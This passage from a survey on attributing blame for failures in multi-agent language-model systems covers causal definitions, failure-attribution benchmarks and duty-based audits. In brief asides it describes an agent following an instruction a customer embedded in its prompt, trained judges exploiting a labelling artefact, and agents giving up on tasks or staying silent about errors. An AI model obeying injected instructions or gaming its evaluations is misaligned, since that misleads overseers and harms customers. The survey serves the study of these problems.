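If the checker had copied database 2, the planner would have updated database 1 and the data would still be gone, so the checker's choice fails the but-for test. But an auditor who sets C to 2 while holding P at 2 gets L = 0, which makes the checker's choice a cause. The planner updated database 2 only because the checker was copying database 1.

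Ranking worlds by normality doesn't help. Given how the assassin behaves, a world with the antidote and the poison in the same drink is abnormal, so we could exclude it. But then the victim's death would have no cause. The bodyguard would no longer count as a cause, and neither would the assassin, because poisoning the water would also have put both in the same drink.

### What each agent knew

Triantafyllou and colleagues look for a solution in the information that each agent acted on. They start from a standard model of several agents who act repeatedly and see only part of what is going on. At each time step:

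- the state of the world follows from the previous state and everyone's previous actions;
- each agent observes something about the new state;
- each agent updates its information state, meaning everything it uses to make its decision;
- each agent chooses an action based on its information state.

Each of these steps becomes a structural equation with its own random noise, which makes the model a structural causal model. Fixing the noise fixes the whole run. For a language-model agent, the information state would be the context. Only actions can be causes or be held fixed, so a dropped payment message like the one in Sharma's simulated shop could not count as a cause.

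They then propose two requirements for any definition of a cause. The first, counterfactual eligibility, is that an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined run, where the outcome changes, as in the actual one. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a glass and uses the second only if the glass is still clean. He poisons it at the first chance and holds back at the second. To save the victim, we have to stop him both times, so the but-for test returns both actions as the cause, even though the second was holding back. Eligibility removes the second action because he would have found a clean glass at that point in the imagined run, whereas in reality he found a poisoned one.

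The second requirement is that the cause and the actions held fixed with it must be minimal together, whereas the Halpern-Pearl definition requires only the cause to be minimal. To count the checker's choice as a cause, the auditor needs two actions, C and P, although changing P alone would have prevented the loss.

Their own definition meets both requirements and works in three steps:

1. Find a minimal set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome.
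2. For each action in the set, compare the agent's information state in the real run and in the changed run.
3. The actions with unchanged information states are the cause. The others are the contingency, the conditions under which it is a cause.

Unlike the witness in the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the contingency can give actions values they didn't have.

| Case | But-for test | Modified Halpern-Pearl definition | Triantafyllou and colleagues |
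|---|---|---|---|
| Assassin with two chances | poisoning first and holding back later, as a pair | the first poisoning | the first poisoning |
| Antidote and poison | assassin's choice | assassin's choice, bodyguard's choice | assassin's choice |
| Checker and planner | planner's choice | planner's choice, checker's choice | planner's choice |

Under Lee and Bareinboim's definition, the checker also wouldn't be a cause, because the planner's choice responds to the checker's and so can't serve as a witness. But the two definitions give different results for the clean-up job that cancels itself when it finds the agent's deletion request. Lee and Bareinboim class that request as a switch. Under the definition based on information states, the minimal set contains the request and the job's decision to stay idle. Without the request, the job would have had different information, so its decision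 goes into the contingency and the request is the cause, which seems the better answer.

The definition is harder to apply to language models, whose context normally includes everything earlier in the conversation. Suppose an agent makes two mistakes in one run, either of which would have been enough for the failure. Preventing the failure means changing both, but changing the first also changes the context for the second. The second mistake then becomes part of the contingency, and the first is the only cause. An auditor could compare only the relevant parts of the context, but would have to decide which those are.

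### The Goofspiel experiment

Goofspiel is a bidding game. Each player holds cards numbered from 1 to N, and a shuffled deck of prize cards has the same numbers. In each round, the players see a prize card and bid one card each at the same time. The highest bidder wins points equal to the prize card's number.

Triantafyllou and colleagues used teams of two and added the partners' bids together. The two agents under study followed simple rules. One tried to match the prize with a card of the same value, and the other played its highest card for big prizes and its lowest for small ones. Each knew its own hand, the prize and whether its team was winning. Their opponents chose partly at random. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers took 50 games the agents had failed to win and searched the alternative bids for causes.

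A five-card game in which all four players matched every prize ended in a 0–0 draw. Under the new definition, even this simple failure had 19 combinations of a cause and a witness, each a different minimal way the agents could have won.

In the six-card games, the two agents made 12 bids between them. In at least half of these games, the older definitions broke the requirements this often:

| | But-for test | Modified Halpern-Pearl definition |
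|---|---|---|
| Bids that should not have been part of a cause (eligibility) | 3 or more of 12 | 2 or more of 12 |
| Causes that were not minimal together with their contingency | none | 4 or more |

Most of these games had at least 13 causes.

Correcting the violations changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined 50% to 112% in the game most affected under each method of calculating responsibility. The total can exceed 100% because it adds both agents' changes. The researchers wrote the requirements themselves, so the experiment measures how often the older definitions disagree with the new requirements. The argument that the older definitions are wrong still depends on the examples with poison. Goofspiel probably produces more disagreement than many other settings would, because playing a different card early on always changes the player's later hand.

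Removing the causes that were not minimal changed the usual degree of responsibility in only 1 of the 250 games, presumably because this measure depends only on each agent's worst case. However, the eligibility corrections affected it more than they affected any other method.

It also has a weakness that matters more for audits. An agent with m actions in a cause gets responsibility m/k, where k counts all the actions in the cause and the contingency. An assassin who would have tried again gets 1/2, because his second attempt counts towards k, while one who planned no second attempt gets 1. Likewise, if two coding agents each deleted a database, the one that would otherwise have deleted it a step later would get half the responsibility of the one that would have stopped. Triantafyllou and colleagues fix this by leaving the agent's own actions in the contingency out of k, which gives both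 assassins 1. They also average over many causes instead of using one.

### Effects that travel through other agents

An action may have caused an outcome directly or by changing what other agents did, and knowing that it was a cause doesn't show which. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, separate the two effects by imagining a run in which the original action stays in place but every agent afterwards acts as it would have if that action had been different.

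Let Y be the recorded outcome, Y₁ the expected outcome with the action changed, and Y₂ the expected outcome of the mixed run. Then

Y₁ − Y = (Y₂ − Y) + (Y₁ − Y₂)

The first bracket is the total agent-specific effect, meaning the effect that occurs through the agents' later behaviour. The second is the effect that occurs through the environment.

Their main example is a simulated intensive-care patient with sepsis. An AI recommends treatments, a clinician can override them, and in the recorded run the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of succeeding. Of those 82 percentage points, 37.4 come from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards and 44.6 from the change in the patient's condition.

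Shapley values divide the first part among the agents. A coalition's value is the effect of the change when only its members respond to it and the other agents repeat their recorded actions. In this example, the AI gets a larger share than the clinician. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI's responses should bear only 73.5% of the blame for the action at step 10. This figure excludes the part of the effect that came through the AI's responses.

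They also tested 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments, all with large effects. Measuring the AI's and the simulated clinician's effects separately and adding them up missed the total by as much as 95%. Shapley values do add up to the total. The clinician's share fell as the clinician overrode the AI less often, and it reached zero when there were no overrides.

In a second experiment, a planner built on a Llama 2 language model told two trained programs which objects to collect in a grid and where to deliver them. The researchers forced one program to disobey and take a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner then sent it to a different destination. The planner's Shapley value was still zero, and the program received all of the effect attributed to the agents. When the researchers changed the planner's instruction instead, the total effect was the same, but all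 of it came through the program's response.

These results show a problem with using the method to separate a model from its tools. A model that acts only through tool calls can't change the environment itself, so if the tools count as agents, its later decisions always get zero. It makes more sense to treat the tools as part of the environment. The first bracket then measures what the model went on to do, and the second measures what the tools did with the original call. In the PocketOS deletion, a mixed run would keep the request and replace only what the agent did next. The volume would still be gone, so the whole effect would travel through the environment. That would show how the damage happened, but not whether Railway's API was at fault.

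Mixed runs are also hard to produce with real agents. For example, an action from the changed run may refer to a file that doesn't exist in the original one. The calculation depends on an assumption about how the same random noise would have affected the run after the change, which recorded runs can't confirm.

### What a component could have done

The checker looked blameless because it could copy only one database. If it could have copied both, doing so would have saved the data whatever the planner did, and its choice would be a but-for cause. The verdict on the checker therefore depends on whether copying both was a real option.

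Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield (2026), in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*, argue that an alternative should count only if the agent could have carried it out. In their example, an alarm sounds too late for a person to stop an automated process. Setting "the person stops it" to 1 in the causal model still prevents the accident, which makes it seem as if the person had a chance. The investigation should instead look at why the person had so little time.

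They leave the equations of the causal model unchanged and add three things: a list of the variables each agent controls, a cost for each action, and a condition, called a gate, that determines when the action is available. The gate depends on what the agent could observe. An agent could have prevented an outcome only if some sequence of available actions that it had the resources to carry out would have prevented it. Copying both databases would count only if the checker had access to both, could see that an update was coming, and had enough storage and time.

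The approach also covers actions that need several parties. Suppose a system pauses only if three of five people approve within a time limit. An auditor could set the variable "the system pauses" to 1 and find that this prevents a loss, but nobody controls that variable directly. Any three of the five could have prevented the loss by approving within the time limit, but no single person could have prevented it alone, and no group could have prevented it after the limit had passed.

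Chakraborty and colleagues bring norms into a causal test by treating organisational rules, norms and contracts as limits on which interventions are feasible, just like a lack of time. An earlier draft, *Feasible Counterfactual Reasoning for Responsibility and Recourse*, refers to interventions that are "physically or normatively impossible" for an agent. But an agent may still be able to do what a norm forbids. It can't delete a database with a token that lacks the permission, but it can ignore a sentence in its prompt that forbids deletion.

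Treating rules as gates would also let suppliers protect themselves. A supplier could write a contract that forbids its checker to delay updates, and the checker would then not count among the components that could have prevented the loss. An auditor can deal with this by including whoever wrote the rule as another agent. It also helps if the rules were on record before the incident, as registered duties are.

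In the proposal's defence, investigators using the Halpern-Pearl approach already bring in norms when they rank worlds by normality, and the proposal at least states its norms as explicit conditions that others can dispute. It also leaves the equations unchanged, so an auditor can report separately which changes would have prevented the failure and who could have made them.

The limits are less effective for language models than for people, because a model could nearly always have stopped to ask a person. The gates would rule out that option if nobody was there to answer, but not just because the model was very unlikely to ask.

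### Two cars on an icy road

Often an agent can try to prevent an outcome but may not succeed. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use probabilities to allow for this. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow and crash because neither brakes. Braking would have failed to stop car 1 with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6.

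They divide responsibility with Shapley values. The value of a coalition is the probability of a crash when its members behave as they did and everyone else does whatever makes a crash least likely:

| Cars that keep their actual behaviour | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Car 1 only | 0.6 |
| Car 2 only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

Car 1's responsibility is ½ [(0.6 − 0.12) + (1 − 0.2)] = 0.64, and car 2's is ½ [(0.2 − 0.12) + (1 − 0.6)] = 0.24. These add up to 0.88, the part of the risk the cars could have avoided. Nobody is responsible for the other 0.12, and if both had braked and still crashed, each would have a responsibility of zero.

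The method also assigns the planner a responsibility of 1 and the checker a responsibility of 0. If the planner keeps to its rule of avoiding the busy database, the data are lost whichever database the checker copies. If only the checker keeps to its choice, the planner can update the database that has a copy.

One limitation is that Mu and Najib assume each agent's behaviour depends only on the current state, not on earlier states. For a language model, the state would have to include the whole conversation, which would make the number of possible states enormous. The degrees also describe the agents' strategies instead of a particular run, so an agent that takes a risk gets the same degree whether or not the harm occurs.

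More awkwardly, car 1 has the greater responsibility because it was better at stopping. If its brakes had been as bad as car 2's, each car's responsibility would have been 0.32. That would have halved car 1's responsibility, even though it made the same decision not to brake. To remove the incentive to fit worse brakes, the model would have to include the builder's choice of brakes as another decision.

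## Benchmarks that ask for one decisive error

Most benchmarks for failure attribution accept only one answer per failed run, even though a simple five-card game of Goofspiel had 19 combinations of a cause and a witness. The best known benchmark, Who&When, from 2025, contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Human annotators read the record of each run and named one agent and one step as responsible for the failure. A method under test, usually a language model acting as a judge, reads the same record and has to name the same agent and step.

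Automatically generated teams produced 126 of the runs and hand-crafted teams produced 58, according to *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark that reuses part of the data. *CatchBench* treats the two sets of runs as distinct populations because their formats and typical lengths differ.

### The earliest error

The annotators looked for the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistaken step whose correction alone would have made the run succeed. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, write a close variant of this rule as

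k = min { j : some replacement sⱼ′ makes R(τ, j, sⱼ′) succeed }

Here R(τ, j, sⱼ′) is the recorded run τ replayed from step j with sⱼ′ in place of the original step. The condition inside the braces is the but-for test for a single step. If several steps pass, the "min" selects the earliest as the root cause, and Zhu and colleagues treat the others as its consequences.

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Who&When run in which the rule works well. The agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12, a browsing agent fetched a table that correctly listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent left that film out of its top ten and included the next one down. Step 19 then gave the answer as five, when the correct count was six. Writing "six" at step 19 would also have fixed the answer, but the annotators chose step 16 because step 19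 only passed on the mistake made there.

The tie-breaking rule can select the wrong step when someone applies it by replay. Suppose that 20 sound steps come before the mistake, and that rerunning the agent from any one of them has a 5% chance of rescuing the run by luck. If an investigator tests each step once, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one of these reruns succeeds, and the rule will then select a sound step instead of the mistake. Under Shah's latest-step rule, more reruns instead push the selected step towards the end of the run.

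### Failures without a decisive error

In the table below, A and B are two faults and A comes first. It assumes that correcting one of them doesn't change whether the other occurs.

| What happened | Steps that pass the test | Answer under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both had to go wrong | A and B | A |
| Either A or B was enough | none | none |
| A caused the failure before B could | none | none |
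| A went wrong and a later check, B, missed it | A and B | A |

The rule therefore can't represent overdetermination or preemption, and it always selects an error over the check that should have caught it. In a real run the assumption may not hold. If correcting A also makes the agent avoid B, A passes in the second and third rows too.

Annotators have to name a step even when no step qualifies. When no single correction would rescue the run, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the decisive error as the step whose correction reduces the failure most. That helps if failure comes in degrees, as with a report with several wrong figures. It doesn't help with the shop's two outdated sources, because correcting only one of them doesn't reduce the failure at all.

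It isn't clear how common such failures are. Canale and Soulis had 13 recent models propose a single corrected action for each of 62 failed runs, and for 5 of the runs no model's correction ever worked. Those five runs may have no decisive error, or the models may have missed a correction that would work.

Omissions cause more trouble for these benchmarks. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents that change an airline's or a shop's database. After each change an agent made, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the required final database. They defined the decisive step as the first change after which this was impossible, which may come later than the earliest correctable mistake. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had such a step, with a share of about 2% for the shop and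 nearly 40% for the airline. In most of the failures without one, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a person while it could still have succeeded.

Naagarajan and Streif's convention is to label such an omission at the step where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. A rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, is therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. The same rule does little better than chance on the failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay. They recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best rule of this kind, whose accuracy anyone can calculate from the published labels.

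### Scores from 2025 and 2026

In the first tests on Who&When, the best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Results varied with the model, the length of the run and whether the judge saw the correct answer to the task. Naagarajan and Streif quote step accuracies of 25.5% and 8.8% for the two subsets. Their average, weighted by the number of runs in each subset, is 20.2%, so these figures and the 14.2% can't have been measured under the same conditions. According to Wang and colleagues, step accuracy in the original study averaged around 15% for runs of about 10 steps and fell to nearly zero for runs approaching 100 steps.

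By October 2026, Deng and colleagues had correctly identified the responsible agent in 72.3% of the full set of 184 runs and the decisive step in 52.7%, among the highest published scores for that set. Their method, DeFA, uses a language model to work out which earlier steps each step relied on, mark suspicious steps and trace their effects. Without rerunning anything, the model then judges from reading which step's correction would have saved the run.

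Deng and colleagues also ran the three original judging methods with GLM-5.2, a 2026 model, and repeated all the tests on 300 text runs from the successor benchmark, Who&When Pro. The figures are percentages.

| Method, with GLM-5.2 | Who&When: agent | Who&When: step | Who&When: within three steps | Who&When Pro: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole run at once | 62.5 | 17.9 | 68.5 | 69.7 |
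| Judge one step at a time | 46.7 | 27.2 | 60.9 | 69.0 |
| Halve the run repeatedly | 54.9 | 31.5 | 60.9 | 64.3 |
| DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 71.7 | 80.3 |

On Who&When, a judge that reads the whole run usually picks a step close to the annotated one but seldom the exact step. The same judge is nearly four times as accurate on Who&When Pro, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the benchmark. Small differences between methods also mean little, because with 184 runs the 95% interval around a score of 52.7% extends from about 45% to 60%.

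Other published scores are hard to compare with these. *CatchBench* leaves out the 58 hand-crafted runs. Wang and colleagues give their method the correct answer to the task, which a company investigating a real failure may not have. The official rules of Who&When Pro accept any of several answers for some runs, and only 89 of the 300 runs count towards the score for naming the agent.

Even imperfect diagnoses can be useful. Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses into a system that turns lessons from past runs into written skills, and accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the system used its own diagnoses. For an engineer, this is good evidence that the diagnoses help, but an auditor would still have to explain why nearly half of the named steps differ from the annotators'.

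### What was run and what was read

Later projects replaced some of the annotators' reading with reruns. *AgenTracer* takes its labels from counterfactual replay and from faults that a program injects. It used these labels to train an 8-billion-parameter model that reads the record without rerunning anything. On Who&When, this model beat two much larger models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, by up to 18.18%.

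Labelling by replay takes a lot of compute because every candidate step needs its own correction and rerun. Zhu and colleagues reduce the compute by finding a successful run of the same task and testing only the places where the two runs diverge. They drop the task if the model never succeeds within the allowed number of attempts, so their method, like resampling, misses mistakes that a model makes every time.

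Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) built *Who&When Pro* from successful runs instead. They replayed the beginning of a run exactly, injected one error by adding an instruction to the model's prompt at a chosen step, and let the agent continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs with text, images or video. According to *ReCast* (2026), which trains a judge on the data, the benchmark keeps only injections that turn success into failure.

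TraceElephant, another successor, gives the judge fuller records, including everything each agent read. According to Canale and Soulis, it showed that full records and reproducible environments improve attribution. Its replay, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe it, returns to the suspected step, changes the input and observes three more steps. This can show that the input affected what the agent did next, but three steps are often too few to reach the outcome.

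| Project | What researchers ran | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | nothing | that correcting the named step would have rescued the run |
| *AgenTracer* | corrected replays and injected faults | the trained model's later diagnoses |
| *Who&When Pro* | a successful beginning, one injected error and the rest of the run | that the agent would have succeeded again without the error |
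| TraceElephant | three steps after an altered input | the effect on the final outcome |
| Naagarajan and Streif | the correct actions on a fresh database | that the agent would have taken those actions |
| Canale and Soulis | the rest of the run, with a replacement action and with the original one | that the replaced step was the root cause |

Many judging methods use a counterfactual definition without testing the counterfactual. Pakhomov and Nijkamp quote one such paper, whose judge "approximates this criterion by reasoning over the logged trajectory". Wang and colleagues' method goes a little further by having a language model write corrected steps and simulate the result, but only in text.

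### Is an injected error the cause by definition?

There is a good argument that the injected error fits the definition of a decisive error, and no one has to interpret the record to show it. The run succeeded without the error and failed with it. Every earlier step came from a successful run, so the injected step is also the earliest mistake.

The argument assumes that the agent would have succeeded again if it had resumed without the error. Suppose researchers inject 100 errors, one per run. Fifty of them cause the agent to fail. The other 50 are harmless, but the agent fails in 10 of those runs for unrelated reasons. The researchers keep the 60 failed runs and wrongly label the injected error as the cause in 10 of them, or 17%. To measure the actual rate of wrong labels, they would have to resume each run several times without the injection. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that *Who&When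 Pro* also has no replay certificate.

A later component might also have caught the error. Suppose a researcher makes the shop's agent draft a $500 limit and the scaffold sends the draft unchecked. The draft is labeled as the decisive error because the researcher changed it, although the missing check was also a but-for cause. If the researcher had instead disabled a working check, the scaffold would have been labeled.

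Keeping only failed runs makes this worse. If a later step catches the injected error and the run succeeds, the benchmark discards the run. In every remaining run, any later step that could have caught the error failed to do so, and the label doesn't record that failure. Training a judge on these labels therefore doesn't teach it to look for missed checks.

Calling the agent's step the first cause is also odd when the agent was following an instruction that someone had put into its prompt. An auditor of the refund agent would want to know how the customer's embedded instruction reached the model, but such a label would identify only the decision to refund.

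### Errors that give themselves away

An injected error can be much easier to find than a natural one. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a word-counting classifier to pick the most suspicious step in a run. It reads each step's text alone, so it can't compare a claim with what happened earlier. For ALFAgent, an agent in Who&When Pro that plays household text games, it found the injected error in all 311 runs, relying heavily on common words such as "already", "so" and "now". Three language models that read the whole run, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, found between 56% and 59% of the errors.

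Some mistakes may be obvious from the step alone. In one run, the agent declared a book ready to be placed before it had found one. But the injection also left an artefact in ALFAgent's records. In 310 of the 311 runs, the model's written reasoning stopped at the injected step, because the resumed steps contained no reasoning. Picking the last step with any reasoning therefore identified the injected step 99.7% of the time.

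Xu and Gao then trained two small models on these labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, the smaller model's score fell by about 98 points and the larger model's by 31 to 36. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been trained on the labels, lost at most 9 points. The trained models had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, and no one could have detected this from their original scores alone.

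The AFTraj benchmark mixes injected errors with failures that agents produced themselves, and its results vary with the kind of failure. The figures are percentages of first errors located correctly.

| Method | Injected errors (108) | Natural failures (55) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads one turn at a time | 65.7 | 20.0 | 50.3 |
| Classifier that uses a model's internal states | 77.8 | 30.9 | 62.0 |
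| GPT-4.1 | 48.1 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9 | 54.5 | 60.7 |

The one-turn classifier performs as well as GPT-4.1 overall but would perform much worse than it if all the failures were natural, as they are in an audit. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since every coding failure in this test was injected and most of the natural failures came from other kinds of work. In a larger experiment restricted to one kind of task, a turn's wording still helped locate injected errors but not natural ones.

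Who&When Pro's higher scores are therefore weak evidence that judges have become better at diagnosing real failures. When researchers inject an error, they know which change the judge should find. Natural failures are more realistic, but their labels are disputed.

### When several answers are right

Different analysts can reasonably blame different steps for the same failure, so some newer benchmarks accept several attributions per failure. When a benchmark accepts only one, a judge that names another valid step is scored as wrong, as Xu and Gao acknowledge about their own scoring.

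Canale and Soulis examined a run that failed because the agent sent a customer an incomplete email. Nine of their 13 models replaced the email at step 43. After each replacement, at least four of five reruns succeeded, compared with one of five when the agent repeated its original action. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34. With that change, three of five reruns succeeded, compared with none without it. By majority vote, the decisive error would be step 43, but under the earliest-error rule it would be step 34 or earlier.

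Across all 62 failures, two models chose the same step 62% of the time. When one model was asked twice, it chose the same step 74% of the time. GPT-6 Astra would have ranked first if Canale and Soulis had scored each model by how often it chose the step most others chose. It ranked eighth when they scored how often its corrections rescued the run. No difference in rescue rate between models was statistically significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons, so the exact ranks mean little, but the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.43.

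People agree much better on whether the agent or the task was at fault than on which step was decisive. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators made the first distinction for failures on a software benchmark, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.929, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best automated judge, which could run code and tests, reached 0.833. Weaker judges too often blamed the task and gave plausible defences of the agent. An auditor can probably rely on careful readers to make this distinction, but not to agree on one step among 40.

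A benchmark that accepts several causes also needs scoring that penalizes blaming every agent. In the Aegis benchmark, the task is to name all the faulty agents, and a partly correct set gets partial credit. Xu and Gao found that naming every agent in every run scored 49.2% on this measure, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When they required the exact set, GPT-4.1 was right in 20.7% of runs, and naming every agent was right in 1.5%.

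### Which component the label names

Who&When's labels identify an agent, not a component. A browsing agent combines a model, a prompt and a browser, and other agents on the team may use the same model. If the annotators blame the browsing agent for a bad search result, its developer still doesn't know whether to change the prompt or replace the search service.

Who&When Pro also labels the kind of error. Its dataset card, *whowhen pro*, lists 17 kinds in six groups: perception, reasoning, planning, action, verification and coordination. Each kind describes what an agent did wrong, so "tool parameter error" means that the agent called a tool incorrectly, not that the tool returned bad data. "Context loss" is the closest to a memory fault, but the card groups it with verification errors and doesn't distinguish between the model ignoring a fact and the scaffold deleting it. ALFAgent works alone,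 so its labels leave the agent field empty and give only a step and an error type.

In the shop example, "hallucination" or "reasoning error" would fit if the model wrote the wrong refund limit of $500 despite having the current page in its context. But if the lookup tool returned last year's page, or the memory held an outdated note, the agent reasoned correctly from bad information and no category fits well. A judge who has to choose one will probably still pick something the agent did, such as failing to verify the figure.

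Fault injection can target parts of a system other than the agent's reasoning. Sharma injected delayed and dropped messages into a simulated payment system, so the labels were infrastructure faults. A company could test its auditors the same way by making the lookup tool return an outdated page in one run, storing an outdated note in memory in another, and having the scaffold delete the current page in a third. The company would have to keep the runs in which a later check caught the fault, because those show which checks work.

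## The Audita experiments and the role of duties

A missed check counts as a failure only if some component was supposed to check. Most attribution methods ignore what each component was supposed to do, but Du and Chen (2026) make it a separate part of the investigation in *Audita*. Their system, meant for accidents among AI agents and robots, first works out whose actions contributed to the harm and then whether any of those participants broke a rule. Du and Chen also ran single-step replay, Shapley values and language-model judges on the same failures, so their experiments are close to a direct comparison of the methods.

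### From signed messages to a verdict

Audita's evidence is the messages that participants send one another. A participant can be a language model, a tool, a robot controller or a human supervisor. Each message contains its author, its content, references to the earlier messages it acts on, the effect its author intends and a digital signature. The system seals messages in batches, so that anyone can later detect a forged or deleted one. An investigation then has five stages:

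1. Verify the record. Only messages with valid signatures, references and seals count as evidence.
2. Check effects. A command remains a candidate only if its intended effect occurred and led, through a chain of referenced messages, to the harm.
3. Grade the remaining candidates with the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition and the degree of responsibility that counts both changed and held variables.
4. Rerun the incident without each proposed cause, and report the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set margin.
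5. Compare each participant's conduct with the duties registered for it. A participant is culpable if it breached a duty and has a grade above zero.

The verdict lists duty, breach, causation and harm separately, as the law of negligence does. A participant that broke a rule without affecting the outcome is in breach but is not a cause. A participant can also be a cause even if it followed every rule.

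Signatures protect the record. When Du and Chen forged entries in an unsigned copy, the analysis blamed an innocent participant in all 450 trials, while the same forgeries had no effect on the signed version. But a signature proves only who wrote a message and that nobody changed it afterwards. The references are less reliable evidence, because a language model may be wrong about which messages it relied on. The rerun can reveal that the model listed a message it ignored, but a message it left out may never become a candidate, in which case no rerun will test it.

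Some component faults also produce no message to sign. In the refund example, the lookup tool could sign the page it returned, but a scaffold that cuts the page from the context sends no message. An auditor could identify the scaffold as the cause only if someone had registered a duty for it to keep the page.

### Two planners and one unsafe plan

In Du and Chen's example of overdetermination, two planners each produce an unsafe plan, a dispatcher turns the plans into one command, and a robot carries it out. Either plan would have been enough. If 1 means that a participant sent its message or carried out its command, the harm is

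Y = (A₁ ∨ A₂) ∧ D ∧ R

The dispatcher's command refers to both plans, so both pass the check on effects. Removing either plan alone leaves Y at 1, and removing both makes it 0. The two plans therefore form one cause with two parts, and each planner gets a grade of ½. The dispatcher and the robot are but-for causes, each with a grade of 1. Audita labels them conduits because they faithfully passed on what they received.

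If the dispatcher had referred only to the first plan, the first planner's grade would have been 1 and the second's 0. Du and Chen built pairs of simulated accidents to test this difference. The transcripts in each pair are identical, but in one accident the second command takes effect and in the other it reaches a machine that someone has locked out. A judge who reads only the transcript must give both accidents the same answer, so one answer will be wrong.

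If someone deletes the second plan from the sealed record, the investigator can still see that a message is missing but can't tell whether it mattered. Audita then reports a range of ½ to 1 for the first planner.

### Errors on live failures

For the live experiment, Du and Chen used a team of language models, all running Qwen2.5-72B (2024), to solve school maths problems. A planner assigned the work, three solvers answered independently, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen injected faults into three sets of 480 cases and compared each method's grades with labels they had confirmed by replay. An error of 0 means the grades match the labels.

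| Method | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.589 |
| Single-step replay | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Audita with duties, given the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita with duties, not given the correct answers | 0.159 |

Without duties, Audita does no better than single-step replay, and its error is nearly twice that of Shapley values. All of Audita's lead therefore comes from the duties, and the experiment doesn't show that Halpern-Pearl grades are better than Shapley values for ordinary failures.

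The lead over Shapley values is also small. The version of Audita that was given the answers led by 0.053, while the standard deviation across the three sets was 0.035 for that version and 0.042 for Shapley. On the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, Shapley had the lower error, at 0.041 against 0.111. Audita was ahead by 0.037 on Llama-3.1-8B, but with only 25 incidents. Du and Chen conclude that Audita's advantage grows with the model's capability, but three models are weak evidence for such a trend.

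### Why a silent checker is nearly always a cause

Du and Chen report that a solver and the aggregator were joint causes in 95% to 98% of these failures, although they had expected few to have joint causes. The counts for the three sets are 56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41. The second set is below the reported range, at 91%, but the overall share is 95%.

For example, suppose two solvers answer 12, which is correct, and a third answers 15. The aggregator has a duty to report the majority answer but reports 15. The team would have been right if the third solver had answered 12 or if the aggregator had done its duty, so the solver's error and the aggregator's breach of duty are both but-for causes.

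If the aggregator had done its duty, there would have been no failure to investigate. Suppose it catches 90 of every 100 solver errors. It is a fairly good checker, but it is still a cause of all ten remaining failures. The 95% figure is largely a result of looking only at failures, so it is weak evidence of how often aggregators fail.

Agents also fail to check each other's work in systems that Du and Chen did not build. In 58.7% of the failed runs in Who&When, they found that a verifier, orchestrator or similar agent stayed silent during the decisive error and was not blamed in the human labels. They identified these agents by role name, and nobody reran the tasks to see whether speaking up would have helped. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs, most of them also from Who&When. In 72% of the runs, the record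 contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

Wang and colleagues also searched the raw records and found a scaffold fault that the labels can't represent. In 26 of the 58 runs by hand-crafted teams, a model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the scaffold then submitted a final answer that no agent had produced.

An omission leaves no message, so Audita adds a variable for it when a registered duty required the missing action. Suppose a worker enters a robot's area and the supervisor fails to send the required halt. The harm is Y = C ∧ H, where C is the command to keep moving and H is the missing halt. C and H both get a grade of 1, but only the supervisor breached a duty. Without a registered duty, the model would have no H, and the supervisor couldn't be a cause. Similarly, a dropped payment message couldn't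 be a cause when Sharma tested a method that changes only actions.

This restriction has a philosophical basis. In an example from Halpern and Hitchcock's *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), a homeowner goes on holiday in hot weather, the next-door neighbour does not water the flowers, and the flowers die. Some philosophers say that omissions are never causes, and others say that they are genuine causes. If all omissions count, so does every other neighbour's failure to water the flowers. A third view is that the next-door neighbour's omission is a cause only if that neighbour was supposed to water them. Audita in effect adopts this view, and so do courts to some extent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, liability for failing to prevent harm is exceptional in Anglo-American law and depends on a special relationship, an undertaking or having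 created the danger.

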